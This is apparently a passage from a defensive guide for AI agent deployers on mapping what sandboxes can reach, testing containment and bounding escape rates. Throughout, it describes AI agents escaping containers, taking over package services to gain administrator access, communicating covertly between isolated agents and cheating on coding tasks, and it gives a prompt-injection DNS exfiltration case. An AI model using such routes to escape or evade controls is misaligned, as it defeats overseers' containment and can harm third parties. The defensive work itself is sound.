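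Results for one model may not hold for the next. Mythos Preview escaped from containers that had held Opus 4.5, while Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release. Those results cover only Claude models, so a deployer that lets users choose among several companies' models needs either evidence about each one or a sandbox that is safe with the worst of them.

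The deployer has the most influence over the task. It can check that the agent has the files and access the task requires, give the agent a way to report that it is stuck, and limit how long the agent runs. A coding agent that cannot install a package it needs is in much the same position as the agents in these experiments.

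## How to list what a sandbox can reach and what can reach it

Agents have often gone beyond their intended limits through access nobody had noticed. A reachability inventory lists what a sandbox can reach, directly or through other services, and what can reach it. Only the deployer can compile a full inventory, because a vendor doesn't know what a customer's package mirror connects to, and an outside scan can't show which demonstrations a company still needs. The inventory lists only what the deployer believes, so the deployer needs to test the entries, but can't test routes missing from the list.

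### Drawing the graph

To list what a sandbox can reach, the deployer treats the sandbox and every service as points in a directed graph, with an arrow from A to B if A can send requests to B. The sandbox can reach a service directly if it is one arrow away, and indirectly if the path takes two or more arrows. The deployer starts with the services the sandbox can send requests to, adds the services those can send requests to, and repeats until no new ones appear.

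The full graph shows the worst case, which is what an agent could reach if every service along the way had a flaw. An arrow from a package mirror to a website helps an agent only if the mirror fetches things on request or the agent has taken over the mirror. It is worth marking each arrow "on request" or "after takeover", because the "on request" arrows alone show what an agent can reach without finding any flaw.

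GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that a list of what a sandbox can reach should also include what those services can reach, because an agent that takes over a permitted service gains that service's access. Companies usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it, not by this added access. Such a takeover happened with OpenAI's package service in June and July 2026. The flaws were previously unknown and the software was closed-source, so a check against published vulnerabilities would not have found them. GitLab sells a development platform with its own agent sandbox and draws mainly on one incident, but its reasoning applies to any service with wider access than its callers.

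Arrows show who can send requests, but data can also move where no path of arrows exists. If an agent writes a file to a shared store and a stranger later reads it, both arrows point at the store, so no path leads from the sandbox to the stranger. The deployer therefore also has to record what each service does.

### Finding the direct arrows

The allowlist is the obvious place to start, but the inventory should record its expanded form, because a single entry or setting can permit many domains. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, users of its agent workflows can enter single words such as "python" or "containers", each of which covers a group of domains. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a default setting for Claude Code's cloud sessions, called Trusted, whose allowlist has about 200 entries. They include `gist.github.com`, where any GitHub user can post text,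 and `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers a large part of AWS.

Some traffic never passes through the allowlist, and each such route needs its own arrow. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connectors to outside tools work through Anthropic's servers, and GitHub operations use a separate proxy. Even with network access set to None, the connection to Anthropic's service stays open. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its egress controls, which it calls "documented but easy to miss". Anthropic also exempts Cowork's activity log exports from the agent's allowlist.

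A company may also have more allowlists than it realizes, because each Claude Code cloud environment has its own and administrators can't push one list to every member's environments. Environments shared by administrators appear alongside members' personal ones and do not replace them.

Other routes come from the surrounding network. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. In one, the agent's container could reach cloud storage that held copies of other users' code repositories. In the other, the container had unrestricted outbound access, and its environment variables contained the addresses of internal services. Limits on egress and on access to storage would have closed these routes. A deployer can find similar routes by checking the places in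 its own sandbox where a program would look for settings.

### Four questions about each permitted service

Once the direct arrows are on paper, the deployer can ask the same four questions of every service they lead to.

**Does it fetch or send things on request?** Package mirrors do, and so do some cloud services that seem to handle only internal data. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* notes that Athena, its service for querying stored data, can write to a storage bucket that could belong to anyone. AWS therefore advises against trusting every request that arrives through one of its services, and suggests naming the services allowed to make such requests.

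**Does it store anything that others, including other agents, can read?** Redwood Research reports that OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. Stored material can also outlast the run that created it. According to OpenAI, the service's cache held a signing key and the code to use it, which agents in a later run found, and they regained administrator access.

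**Does it accept strangers' accounts?** If so, an agent can use the service with an attacker's key, as in the leak of files from Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company PromptArmor with finding. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) also notes that anyone with a free account can publish on the npm package registry, and that any AWS customer can create a resource whose address matches `*.amazonaws.com`.

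**Does the service hold stronger credentials than the sandbox?** A mirror may have a login for private registries, and a code-hosting proxy may hold a developer's real token. An agent that takes over the service gets those credentials. Even without taking it over, an agent may be able to misuse the service to do what the credentials allow.

If the answer is "yes", the deployer may be able to keep the service and switch off the features responsible. Those features may be hard to spot from the domain name. PromptArmor points out that `docs.google.com`, which companies allow so that agents can read documents, also hosts forms that anyone can create. An agent can submit data to one with a GET request, the kind normally used to fetch a page. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in Codex that permits only GET and two similar methods. That option blocks ordinary uploads but would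 not stop an agent from sending data through a form.

### A four-line allowlist

Suppose a company lets a coding agent reach four destinations: the AI model's interface, the company's own package mirror, a cloud file store, and a name resolver. The company places no further restrictions on any of them.

| Destination | Fetches or forwards | Others can read what it stores | Accepts strangers' accounts | Stronger credentials | Where it leads |
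|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Yes, if it can fetch web pages | Yes, within the account that uploaded a file | Yes | No | A stranger's account; web pages |
| Package mirror | Yes | Yes, other agents | No | Yes, for private registries | Any public address |
| File store | No | Yes | Yes | No | Any customer's bucket |
| Name resolver | Yes, lookups | No | No | No | The name server of any domain |

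The sandbox can reach four destinations directly. One of them, the mirror, can connect to any public address, so the agent may be able to use it to reach the whole internet indirectly. Not all of the other three can be used to attack a third party, but each can carry data to a stranger.

The first arrow to remove is the one from the mirror to the internet, because it adds the most reach and the mirror needs very little of it. GitLab recommends limiting the mirror's outbound connections to the registries it serves. Removing the arrow from the sandbox to the mirror would also work, but then the agent couldn't install packages.

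GitLab also recommends blocking mirror functions that package installation never uses, such as administration, configuration and token renewal. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a read-only token into an administrator token because the package service did not check the signatures on tokens it renewed. Blocking token renewal would have stopped this even while the flaw was unknown. Normal mirror traffic varies little, so GitLab also suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, and runs of requests for packages that don't exist.

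With the mirror restricted, the other arrows look like this:

| Arrow | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver to any name server | Answer only for permitted names | Lookups of the permitted names |
| File store to strangers' buckets | Allow only the company's buckets and identities | Misuse of the company's own buckets |
| Model interface to strangers' accounts | Pass only requests with the session's own token | Data the agent sends to the model provider |
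| Model interface to web pages | Turn off fetching, or block requests for it | None by this route |

The resolver is often the easiest of these to fix, and it matters outside vendor sandboxes too. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code: Data Exfiltration with DNS*, a planted instruction made Claude Code leak keys from a developer's machine through DNS lookups, because the commands that make lookups ran without approval. Embrace The Red proposed to Anthropic that these commands require approval, which would have given a person the chance to block them.

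The file store needs one rule limiting whose buckets the sandbox can use and another limiting whose credentials it can use there. cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* explains that a private connection from a company's AWS network to S3 reaches every customer's buckets by default, and recommends a policy that allows only buckets in the company's own account. AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* describes a similar arrangement that can also include other accounts the company names. For credentials, AWS lists a control that lets only trusted identities act from a company's network, which would block requests made with an attacker's key.

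If the vendor offers only a hostname filter, it can tell one storage bucket from another only when the bucket's name is in the hostname rather than the path. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements* for Claude Science, its research application, the analysis sandbox always blocks general storage addresses, but users can allow a single bucket by its hostname. The same built-in blocklist covers paste sites, reverse tunnels and chat services that accept posts without an account, and users can't remove anything from it. It is useful to check any allowlist against those categories.

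Anthropic's fix for the model interface in Cowork covers both remaining arrows. The proxy checks the session's token and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

### Indirect paths that a company wants

Some indirect paths are deliberate. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a design in which an agent helps run a company's Kubernetes clusters. The agent can directly reach only name lookup, a gateway and one model interface, and the separate sandboxes that run its code typically have no egress. The agent has no direct path to the server that controls the cluster, but it can still change the cluster because the gateway passes its requests to tool servers that hold the necessary credentials.

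The design is safer because every intended path to the cluster runs through the gateway, which checks a request's arguments as well as the tool's name. The gateway can let an agent resize a service but block it from shrinking the service to zero. The cluster's control server applies overlapping rules in case an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. A deployer reviewing the graph can therefore ask whether each indirect path passes a check that the agent cannot change. If a path has no such check, the deployer should add one or remove the path.

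The paper presents a design and reports no measurements. One of its sample policies restricts web connections to the model interface but lets the agent look up any name. That rule can leave the resolver route open, even though "name lookup" looks like one harmless internal service on a diagram, so the graph needs careful reading.

A network graph also leaves out files that move by means other than the network. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* describes attacks in which an agent stayed inside its sandbox but altered files or settings that a trusted program outside later used. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. The inventory should also include every program that runs or acts on the sandbox's output, such as a build system that automatically executes code the agent wrote. Those programs should treat the output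 as untrusted.

### A register of public endpoints

The inbound half of the list is a register of every application, tunnel, preview and demonstration the organisation has on vendors' platforms. It has to cover more than the agents' own sandboxes, because the application OpenAI's agents used on Modal was a customer's separate project. Each entry needs to record the service's owner, its authentication, whether it runs code that callers submit, its outbound access, the credentials it can reach and its expiry date. Most of these fields correspond to measures Modal recommended after the intrusion. The owner and expiry date are included so that someone applies those measures and eventually shuts the service down.

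An invented company's register might look like this:

| Endpoint | Owner | Authentication | Runs submitted code | Outbound access | Credentials | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader for an old benchmark | Former employee | Shared key | Yes | Open | Write access to storage | No date |
| Python demonstration | Marketing | None | Yes | Open | None | No date |
| Payment notices | Finance | Signature check | No | One internal service | Payment service key | Yearly review |
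| Dashboard preview | One developer | Secret link | No | Blocked | None | In 24 hours |

The "Runs submitted code" field should describe the whole application, so the answer is yes even if a web page passes visitors' code to a sandbox with no public address. The authentication field should describe what a caller must present, because "internal" or "private" may mean only that nobody has published the link. One of the products that Eykholt and colleagues tested published its users' agents at randomly generated public addresses, which are hard to guess but easy to forward.

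### Where the entries come from

No single source will find every endpoint.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor account listings | Sandboxes, functions and open ports in known accounts | Accounts that staff opened themselves; logins inside the application |
| DNS and certificate records | Names under the company's own domains | Addresses under the vendor's domain |
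| Billing | Vendors that nobody mentioned | Free accounts; what each service exposes |
| Traffic logs | Connections that have happened | Routes nobody has used; traffic that avoids the logging point |
| Outside scans | What a stranger can see | Long random names; services that run for minutes |

Vendor listings are the best starting point because they usually show the settings too. A listing that covers only running sandboxes can miss a paused one that wakes when a request arrives. Billing records are less detailed, but they can reveal an account that a team opened on a company card without telling anyone.

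Traffic logs help with both halves of the inventory, but only for traffic that passes the point where the company logs it. When a company sets up an internal package mirror for Claude Science, the application contacts the mirror directly while building an environment, so the proxy doesn't log that traffic. Security teams that evaluated Cowork found that the monitoring software on the computer could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring. Even complete logs help only if the company checks them for the right activity. In IBM's tests, existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services.

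A log of hostnames also leaves out the account and the path, so it can show that an agent contacted a storage service but may not show whose bucket it used.

The sources are most useful when the deployer compares them. A vendor in the billing records but not in the register points to a missing entry, as does a public address that nobody claims. The deployer can also use the overlap between sources to estimate roughly how many endpoints are still missing, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the vendor listings show 40 endpoints, and an outside scan finds 10, of which 8 are among the 40. The listings contain 80% of what the scan found. If they also contain 80% of all other endpoints, there are about 50 in total, and 8 are in neither source. The true total is probably higher, because some endpoints, such as a preview in an employee's personal account, are hard to find through either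 source.

### What to fix first

A large company may end up with hundreds of entries. They can be ranked by what a stranger, or the company's own agent, could do if the control on each entry failed. This is easier to establish than the likelihood of an attack, which is hard to judge because agents have found an obscure application that no published scan would have counted.

In the example register, the old grader comes first. A leaked key would let a stranger run code with an open network and write access to the company's storage. The grader's owner has left and nobody needs it, so the company can delete it. The Python demonstration has no credentials to steal, but strangers can already use it to attack other companies, so the company shouldn't wait until the grader is deleted to deal with it. Blocking its egress would remove most of that danger and leave the page working. The payment service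 comes next, since it holds a valuable key but runs only the company's code, and the dashboard preview comes last.

Outbound arrows can go in the same ranking. An arrow to a service that can reach the whole internet or change production systems belongs near the top, even if the service has no known flaw. GitLab's rule is a good guide: if an untrusted workload can reach an internal service, the company should protect that service as if it faced the internet. This will take a lot of work for services built to trust every caller, so it is often easier to block the connection.

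### When the inventory stops being true

An inventory describes the sandbox's connections on the day it was made. OpenAI warns in its report on the July intrusion that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. One team might allow the sandbox to use a shared cache, and another might later give that cache internet access to solve a different problem. Neither change looks dangerous to the person who approves it, and the second doesn't alter the allowlist. The graph will show the new path only if someone redraws it when a permitted service's access changes, as well as when the sandbox's does.

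When a company configures a Python mirror for Claude Science, the application removes the public Python index from its allowlist, but a user can make the index reachable again by adding it back in the settings. GitHub, npm and several other public sources stay on the list, so a company that assumes its mirror is the only source of packages will have an inaccurate inventory from the start.

Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it, whereas a customer can fix the version of a tool it installs locally. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes that the gateway store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description and input format at approval, and block the tool for review if the hash changes. This detects a changed description or input format, but not a change in the server's behaviour that leaves both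 the same.

A deployer should therefore update the relevant entries whenever:

- someone adds an allowlist entry, a connector or a credential;
- a permitted service gains new network access, permissions or features;
- a vendor changes a default, or the company upgrades the software that creates its sandboxes;
- a tool's description changes, or someone discloses a flaw in a permitted service;
- the company switches to a more capable model, which may be able to take over services that the old one could not;
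- an endpoint's owner changes jobs or its expiry date passes.

Automatic checks suit events that leave a record, such as a new allowlist entry or a new public address. After its agents created public load balancers, OpenAI also added controls to stop anyone from creating internet-facing ones in the affected environment. Endpoints that people may legitimately create can be set to shut down on their expiry date unless the owner renews them, so that a forgotten demonstration goes offline even if every other check misses it.

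## How to test containment

A containment test checks the inventory against the real environment by confirming that traffic is blocked or allowed as the deployer intended. Two companies that run their own sandboxes for training AI models have published the results of testing their controls. Both found a control missing, even though running the sandboxes themselves let them see settings that a vendor's customer cannot.

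### Controls that were not there

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon built to run coding agents during training. The service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, and the service labels pods that should have no outbound access. During a live check of some coding tasks, all six pods with this label reached the internet. An unpatched version of the software that creates pods could apply the label, but only a patched version installed the network rules.

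The team had created those six pods for the check. The 2,540 pods already running with the same label all had the rules, so someone who inspected 60 of the 2,546 pods at random would have missed all six about 87% of the time. A test inside every new sandbox would have caught the missing rules. The software now applies the label only if it also installs the rules.

The team found a second gap, this time in the controls on inbound connections. Earlier versions blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but left the port that receives commands without authentication. In a live check, an unrelated pod ran commands in those sandboxes. In a sandbox that grades an agent's work, an intruder could have changed the files and the grade. Yan and colleagues saw no misuse, but they had not audited for it, and the service kept no log of requests. Each sandbox now requires its own token for commands, and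 a second set of rules limits which machines can connect.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at the data company Snowflake. When a sandbox starts, it tries to connect to three metadata addresses, and the run fails if any of them responds. The team also warns that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment". An agent can remove the environment variables that point to a proxy, so these variables, like Union.ai's allowlists, restrict only programs that follow them. The network itself has to block every route except the proxy, and a test should repeat each forbidden request with the proxy settings removed.

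The metadata probe is quick, and an answer is a clear sign that the network policy is missing. Getting no answer is weaker evidence of containment, because a sandbox would also pass if it blocked only those three addresses and left the rest of the internet open, or if its machine had no metadata service.

Liu and colleagues also learned to check whether a security step worked instead of relying on its command to report success. Their system deletes each project's version history from the sandbox because the history can contain the solution to the task. The run continues even if the deletion fails, so nobody would notice. A check for remaining history revealed that an earlier run lacked this control, but only after 240 training steps. A firewall needs a similar check because its setup command can finish normally and still leave the network open.

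### Rules that can fail

The coding agent from the inventory example can reach a model interface, a package mirror, a file store and a name resolver. Its policy might read "no internet access except approved services". Nobody can test that wording because it doesn't specify which program sends what, from where, or what should happen. A testable version would be "A program running as the agent's user in a new sandbox cannot deliver a message to our test server on any port we try."

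Each arrow in the inventory needs at least one such statement. A permitted service needs two, one for the use that should work and one for a use that should be blocked. For example, *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system whose proxy can apply different rules to different paths on the same site. Some of its sandboxes are allowed to download AI models from Hugging Face but not datasets. A test that only checked whether the sandbox could reach the site would miss a mistake in those rules.

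*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a good pattern for containment tests. The researchers ran 12 coding agents in Daytona's sandboxes under their own, stricter policy. Before an agent starts, their software runs three kinds of probe. Direct probes confirm that each restriction works, adversarial probes try simple ways around it, such as another port or a child process, and "enablement" probes confirm that permitted operations still succeed. If a required probe fails, the software discards the sandbox and starts a new one.

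### Running the checks

The deployer first needs a receiver, a server on the public internet that it controls and that records whatever arrives. The receiver's name should not be on the allowlist. The receiver should also act as the name server for a test domain, so that it records DNS lookups that leave the sandbox. Each attempt carries a different random code, so the deployer can match anything that arrives to the check that sent it.

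A receiver is necessary because test results seen from inside a sandbox can be misleading. For example, E2B's firewall can make blocked connections look open. A proxy in one configuration of METR's Hawk does the same, so a port scan finds every port open. The resolver in that configuration also answers ordinary lookups with a placeholder address, even if the name doesn't exist.

A test can also make traffic seem blocked when it isn't. Hawk's sandboxes in that configuration can hold only 64 outbound connections at once, so if a test opens hundreds, an overload could look like a block. A message can also get out even if no reply comes back, and only the receiver's records would show that. Because a broken receiver would also record nothing, the deployer should first check that it works by sending it a code from an ordinary machine.

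The inside checks have to run with the agent's own permissions. In Davidovich and colleagues' setup, the firewall rule applies only to the agent's user account, so a probe run as administrator would not test it. The network block therefore depends on the agent never becoming administrator, and the plan also has to test whether it can.

For the outside checks, the tester uses a machine that has no credentials and is not on the company's network, and tries every address in the register of public endpoints. To check unlisted ports, the deployer can set up a test sandbox with a harmless server that returns only a fixed code. If a public application runs visitors' code, the tester should also submit a harmless program without logging in, because the sandbox behind the application may have no open port of its own. The gap at Amazon is a reason to test from another sandbox in the same account as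 well.

Every test round needs a permitted request that must succeed, such as fetching a known file from the package mirror. Without it, a network outage could make every forbidden request fail and containment appear to work even if it is broken. Making the permitted request both before and after the forbidden ones guards against a connection that drops during the round.

The company in the example might use these checks:

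| Check | Starting point | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a known package from the mirror | Inside, as the agent's user | The right file arrives |
| Send a code to the receiver by name and by address, with and without the proxy settings | Inside | Nothing arrives |
| Look up a unique name under the test domain | Inside | The test domain's name server gets no query |
| Contact the metadata addresses | Inside | No answer |
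| Contact an internal service that the agent does not need | Inside | That service logs no request |
| Ask the package mirror for a page on the receiver | Inside | The mirror refuses, and nothing arrives |
| Save a test file to a second account at the file store | Inside | The store or proxy refuses, and the account stays empty |
| Use a connection opened during setup | Inside, after the policy tightens | The connection has closed |
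| Call each private endpoint without credentials | Outside | The service refuses |
| Contact the harmless server on an unlisted port | Outside | No code comes back |
| Send a command to the sandbox without its token | Another sandbox in the account | The sandbox refuses |

These checks should run whenever a sandbox starts and after every change to its policy. Many sandboxes have an open network during setup and a closed one afterwards, and a connection opened during setup could survive the change. *Avalon-M1* describes a system in which the command to change a policy finishes only when the new policy is in force and every connection made under the old one has closed. If a vendor does not guarantee this, the deployer can test whether old connections survive a policy change. A sandbox restored from a snapshot also needs a new test, because at least one vendor, Upstash, does not carry the network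 policy over.

A change that improves isolation can weaken the egress block. Amazon's outbound rules rely on a packet filter that gVisor only partly supports, so moving the sandboxes from ordinary containers to gVisor could leave the rules ineffective. The deployer should repeat the network checks after changing the isolation method, even if the network policy is unchanged.

*Avalon-M1* also describes an audit mode, in which the proxy logs requests it would have refused but lets them through. This helps a deployer draft an allowlist without breaking the agent's work. But a sandbox left in audit mode by mistake has an open network, and its log could look much like that of a working filter, although the receiver would show that the requests had arrived.

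A check can pass, fail or produce no clear answer, for instance when the receiver is offline. To fail closed, the deployer should let the agent start only after a pass. A program outside the sandbox should make that decision, because the agent's code could alter a result stored inside. Replacing a failed sandbox with a new one lets the work continue, but it can hide a fault that affects, say, one sandbox in ten. The deployer should therefore count the discarded sandboxes and find out why they failed.

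Containment tests also need to be checked. Yan and colleagues deliberately gave their start-up probe wrong settings on 240 new sandboxes, and it rejected all 240. The wrong settings were a time limit and a random seed, so this does not prove that the probe would detect an open network. A deployer can check for that by removing one network rule in a test sandbox and confirming that the agent does not start.

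### What the vendor has to permit

The deployer should read the vendor's rules on security testing before the first run. These are usually in the terms of service or a separate policy on penetration tests. The checks in the table send small amounts of traffic between the deployer's own sandboxes, accounts and servers, which most vendors are likely to treat as normal use. Port scans and repeated requests to a metadata address can look like an attack, so it is sensible to tell the vendor about them in advance.

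The deployer needs the vendor's explicit permission before trying to break into the host machine or reach another customer's workload. The vendor can give it in writing or through a programme such as Vercel's August 2026 challenge, whose rules invited attacks on its isolation. Attacks on a permitted service that another company runs also require explicit permission.

Even with permission, a test should stop once it has established the fault. Yan and colleagues found that pods without the outbound rules could get a session token from the metadata service. They deliberately did not test whether the pods could get credentials.

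### Trials with a capable agent

Fixed checks cover only the routes their writers thought of. *SandboxEval* (Rabin and Hostetler, 2025) provides hand-written test cases for systems that run untrusted code, including attempts to communicate with the outside, change files and read sensitive information. A deployer can start with a set like this, but it won't include the company's own package mirror or file store.

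In a trial, a capable agent gets a goal and enough time to look for routes out of the sandbox that nobody listed. Trials cost more than fixed checks, so they suit a launch, a new model or a major change to the network. The trial sandbox should have the same settings as the real one but contain only invented data and worthless credentials. A second barrier around it should stop anything that gets out, and someone should watch the run and be able to end it. The deployer should get the vendor's permission first, because nobody can predict what the agent will try.

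As in the published experiments, the deployer can tell the agent to escape, to test whether it can, or give it ordinary work, to test whether it escapes without being told to. In both tests, the deployer should count an escape only if there is evidence from outside the sandbox, such as a code that reached the receiver.

Liu and colleagues gave an agent ordinary coding tasks in 60 runs with the network open and the version history in place. The agent cheated in 19 runs by finding the published solution or its tests. It fetched source code over the network in seven runs and found the solution in the history in 17 (some runs used both routes). When the researchers blocked outbound traffic and removed the history, they found no cheating in 60 runs. This is good evidence that the controls helped, but an egress block alone could not have stopped the agent from reading a solution already inside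 the sandbox.

### What clean runs can establish

A trial with no escapes does not mean that the escape rate is zero. Suppose an agent gets out with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent test runs produce no escapes, the deployer can report with 95% confidence that the true escape rate p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were any higher, n runs would produce at least one escape more than 95% of the time. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

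| Clean runs | Upper bound on the escape rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues' 60 clean runs are compatible with a true escape rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 agent tasks a month could have almost 500 escapes each month. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A deployer would need about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim like that from testing alone.

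Small trials also miss problems that are fairly common. In AISI's test, agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of runs. If the true rate is 8%, there is about a 19% chance (0.92^20) that a trial of 20 runs will show no unauthorised actions, and a deployer might then conclude that the sandbox is safe. It takes 36 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. Yan and colleagues tested a method for cleaning sandboxes between uses by grading 787 pieces of work from 86 coding tasks, and found no errors. They based the bound on the 86 tasks, which gave 3.4%. Using 787 would have given about 0.4%, but only by treating repeated tests of one task as independent. They also ran the test without the new method and got 64 wrong results, so the test could detect such errors. A deployer can make a similar check by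 running the trial once in a sandbox with a planted weakness.

Runs can also influence one another, as they did through GitHub in AISI's test, so the deployer should clear every shared store between runs, including the package mirror's cache.

The bound applies only to the model, tasks and time limit in the trial. Further training can change an agent's behaviour quickly, so a clean result from an earlier checkpoint can soon stop being valid. In one of Liu and colleagues' training runs without the history control, the share of attempts that searched the version history for later changes rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, because the training rewarded those searches.

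If the agent escapes, how it got out matters more than how often it does. One escape in 60 runs raises the upper bound on the escape rate only to about 8%, but it proves that a way out exists. The deployer should close that route and restart the count of runs from zero.

### Flaws that no check has found

The main objection to this kind of testing is that passing cannot rule out an unknown flaw in a permitted service. OpenAI's rebuilt package service, for example, blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses less than two days before an agent got out through a different flaw. Repeating those three attempts would not have found that flaw.

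*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a tested system can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. For example, the claim that an agent cannot send customer data to a stranger needs evidence about direct connections, lookups, public endpoints and every permitted service. If nobody has tested the file store, that claim is unsupported, however many direct-connection tests the sandbox passes. Those passes support only the narrower claim that the sandbox cannot connect directly to unlisted addresses.

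Davidovich and colleagues adapted their 205-entry allowlist from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions, so it includes the same services where strangers can open accounts. An agent could upload a file to one of those accounts even if all their probes passed. This did not undermine their experiment, which measured how well agents worked under restrictions, but a deployer with private data would need a shorter list.

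The remaining safeguards are independent layers of control, alerts and repeated testing. For example, a separate limit on the package mirror's own connections still holds if an agent takes over the mirror. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also proposes that any task needing internet access should go through an inspecting proxy and an approval step.

Two layers that each failed 5% of the time would fail together only 0.25% of the time if their failures were independent. But the layers may share an administrator, a configuration file or a kernel, and a single mistake can then disable both. When both layers are on, a blocked request shows only that at least one of them works. The deployer should switch off one layer in a test environment and see whether the other still blocks the request. Error messages can also show which layer blocked a request. In Davidovich and colleagues' setup, the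 proxy returns an HTTP error for an unlisted domain, while the firewall refuses any connection that skips the proxy.

Alerts can catch a new flaw when somebody uses it, but only if someone responds. OpenAI's staff understood the 27 June alert and let the run continue. A test of the alerts should therefore last until the workload has stopped, and the deployer should record how long that took. The test should use more than one log. METR warns that Hawk's proxy log can lose records, so something may have got out even if the log is empty.

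Repeated testing limits how long a known kind of fault can last. If a control fails at a random moment and the test runs every 24 hours, the fault lasts 12 hours on average before the test finds it. A daily test of AWS's Code Interpreter in November 2025 would have shown within a day that the company had withdrawn its fix for the open lookups. A sandbox that runs for days needs tests at the start and while it runs. The deployer can run them from a second sandbox with the same settings, where the agent cannot interfere. But sandboxes that appear identical can differ in protection. Six of Amazon's pods were unprotected even though they had the same label as 2,540 protected ones, so each new sandbox still needs a check from inside it.

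Repeating the same fixed checks won't find a new kind of flaw, so OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environment regularly. METR advises verifying each outside provider, and this check needs repeating whenever the provider changes its service. The best protection against the first use of an unknown flaw is to keep valuable data and credentials out of the sandbox.

### What the controls cost

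Network controls make sandboxes slower to start. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the median time to create a sandbox was 2.2 seconds without the inbound and outbound rules and 3.7 seconds with both. The extra 1.5 seconds hardly matters for an agent that runs for several minutes, but it matters for a service that starts a new sandbox for every short program. When the team requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, delivering them all took 237 to 282 seconds without the rules and 315 seconds in a single run with them.

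Blocking the network also breaks some legitimate work. Yan and colleagues tested the 500 reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 11 (about 2%) got a different result when outbound traffic was blocked. Liu and colleagues excluded nine of the same 500 tasks (also about 2%) because those tasks' tests needed the network. A deployer can find such tasks in advance by running known-good solutions under the new policy.

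Davidovich and colleagues measured much larger costs. Under their strictest policy, the 12 agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. But that policy also took away administrator rights and made most files read-only. The figures for two of the agents help separate the effects:

| Agent | Measure | No restrictions | Without administrator rights | Network and file limits added |
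|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Success rate | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost of all 89 tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 | Success rate | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | Cost of all 89 tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

For both agents, losing administrator rights caused most or all of the drop in success. Adding the network limits and read-only files had little further effect on success but made Grok 4.5 much more expensive to run. The network policy alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible.

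Some of the extra cost probably comes from agents that keep trying after a refusal. On one task, 31 of 36 requests to the main R package repository failed, and the agents then tried other sources until they found a permitted one. Davidovich and colleagues' proxy returned an error with no explanation, whereas the proxy in *Avalon-M1* gives the reason for each refusal, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Nobody has measured how much this saves, but deployers can easily try it before loosening the policy.
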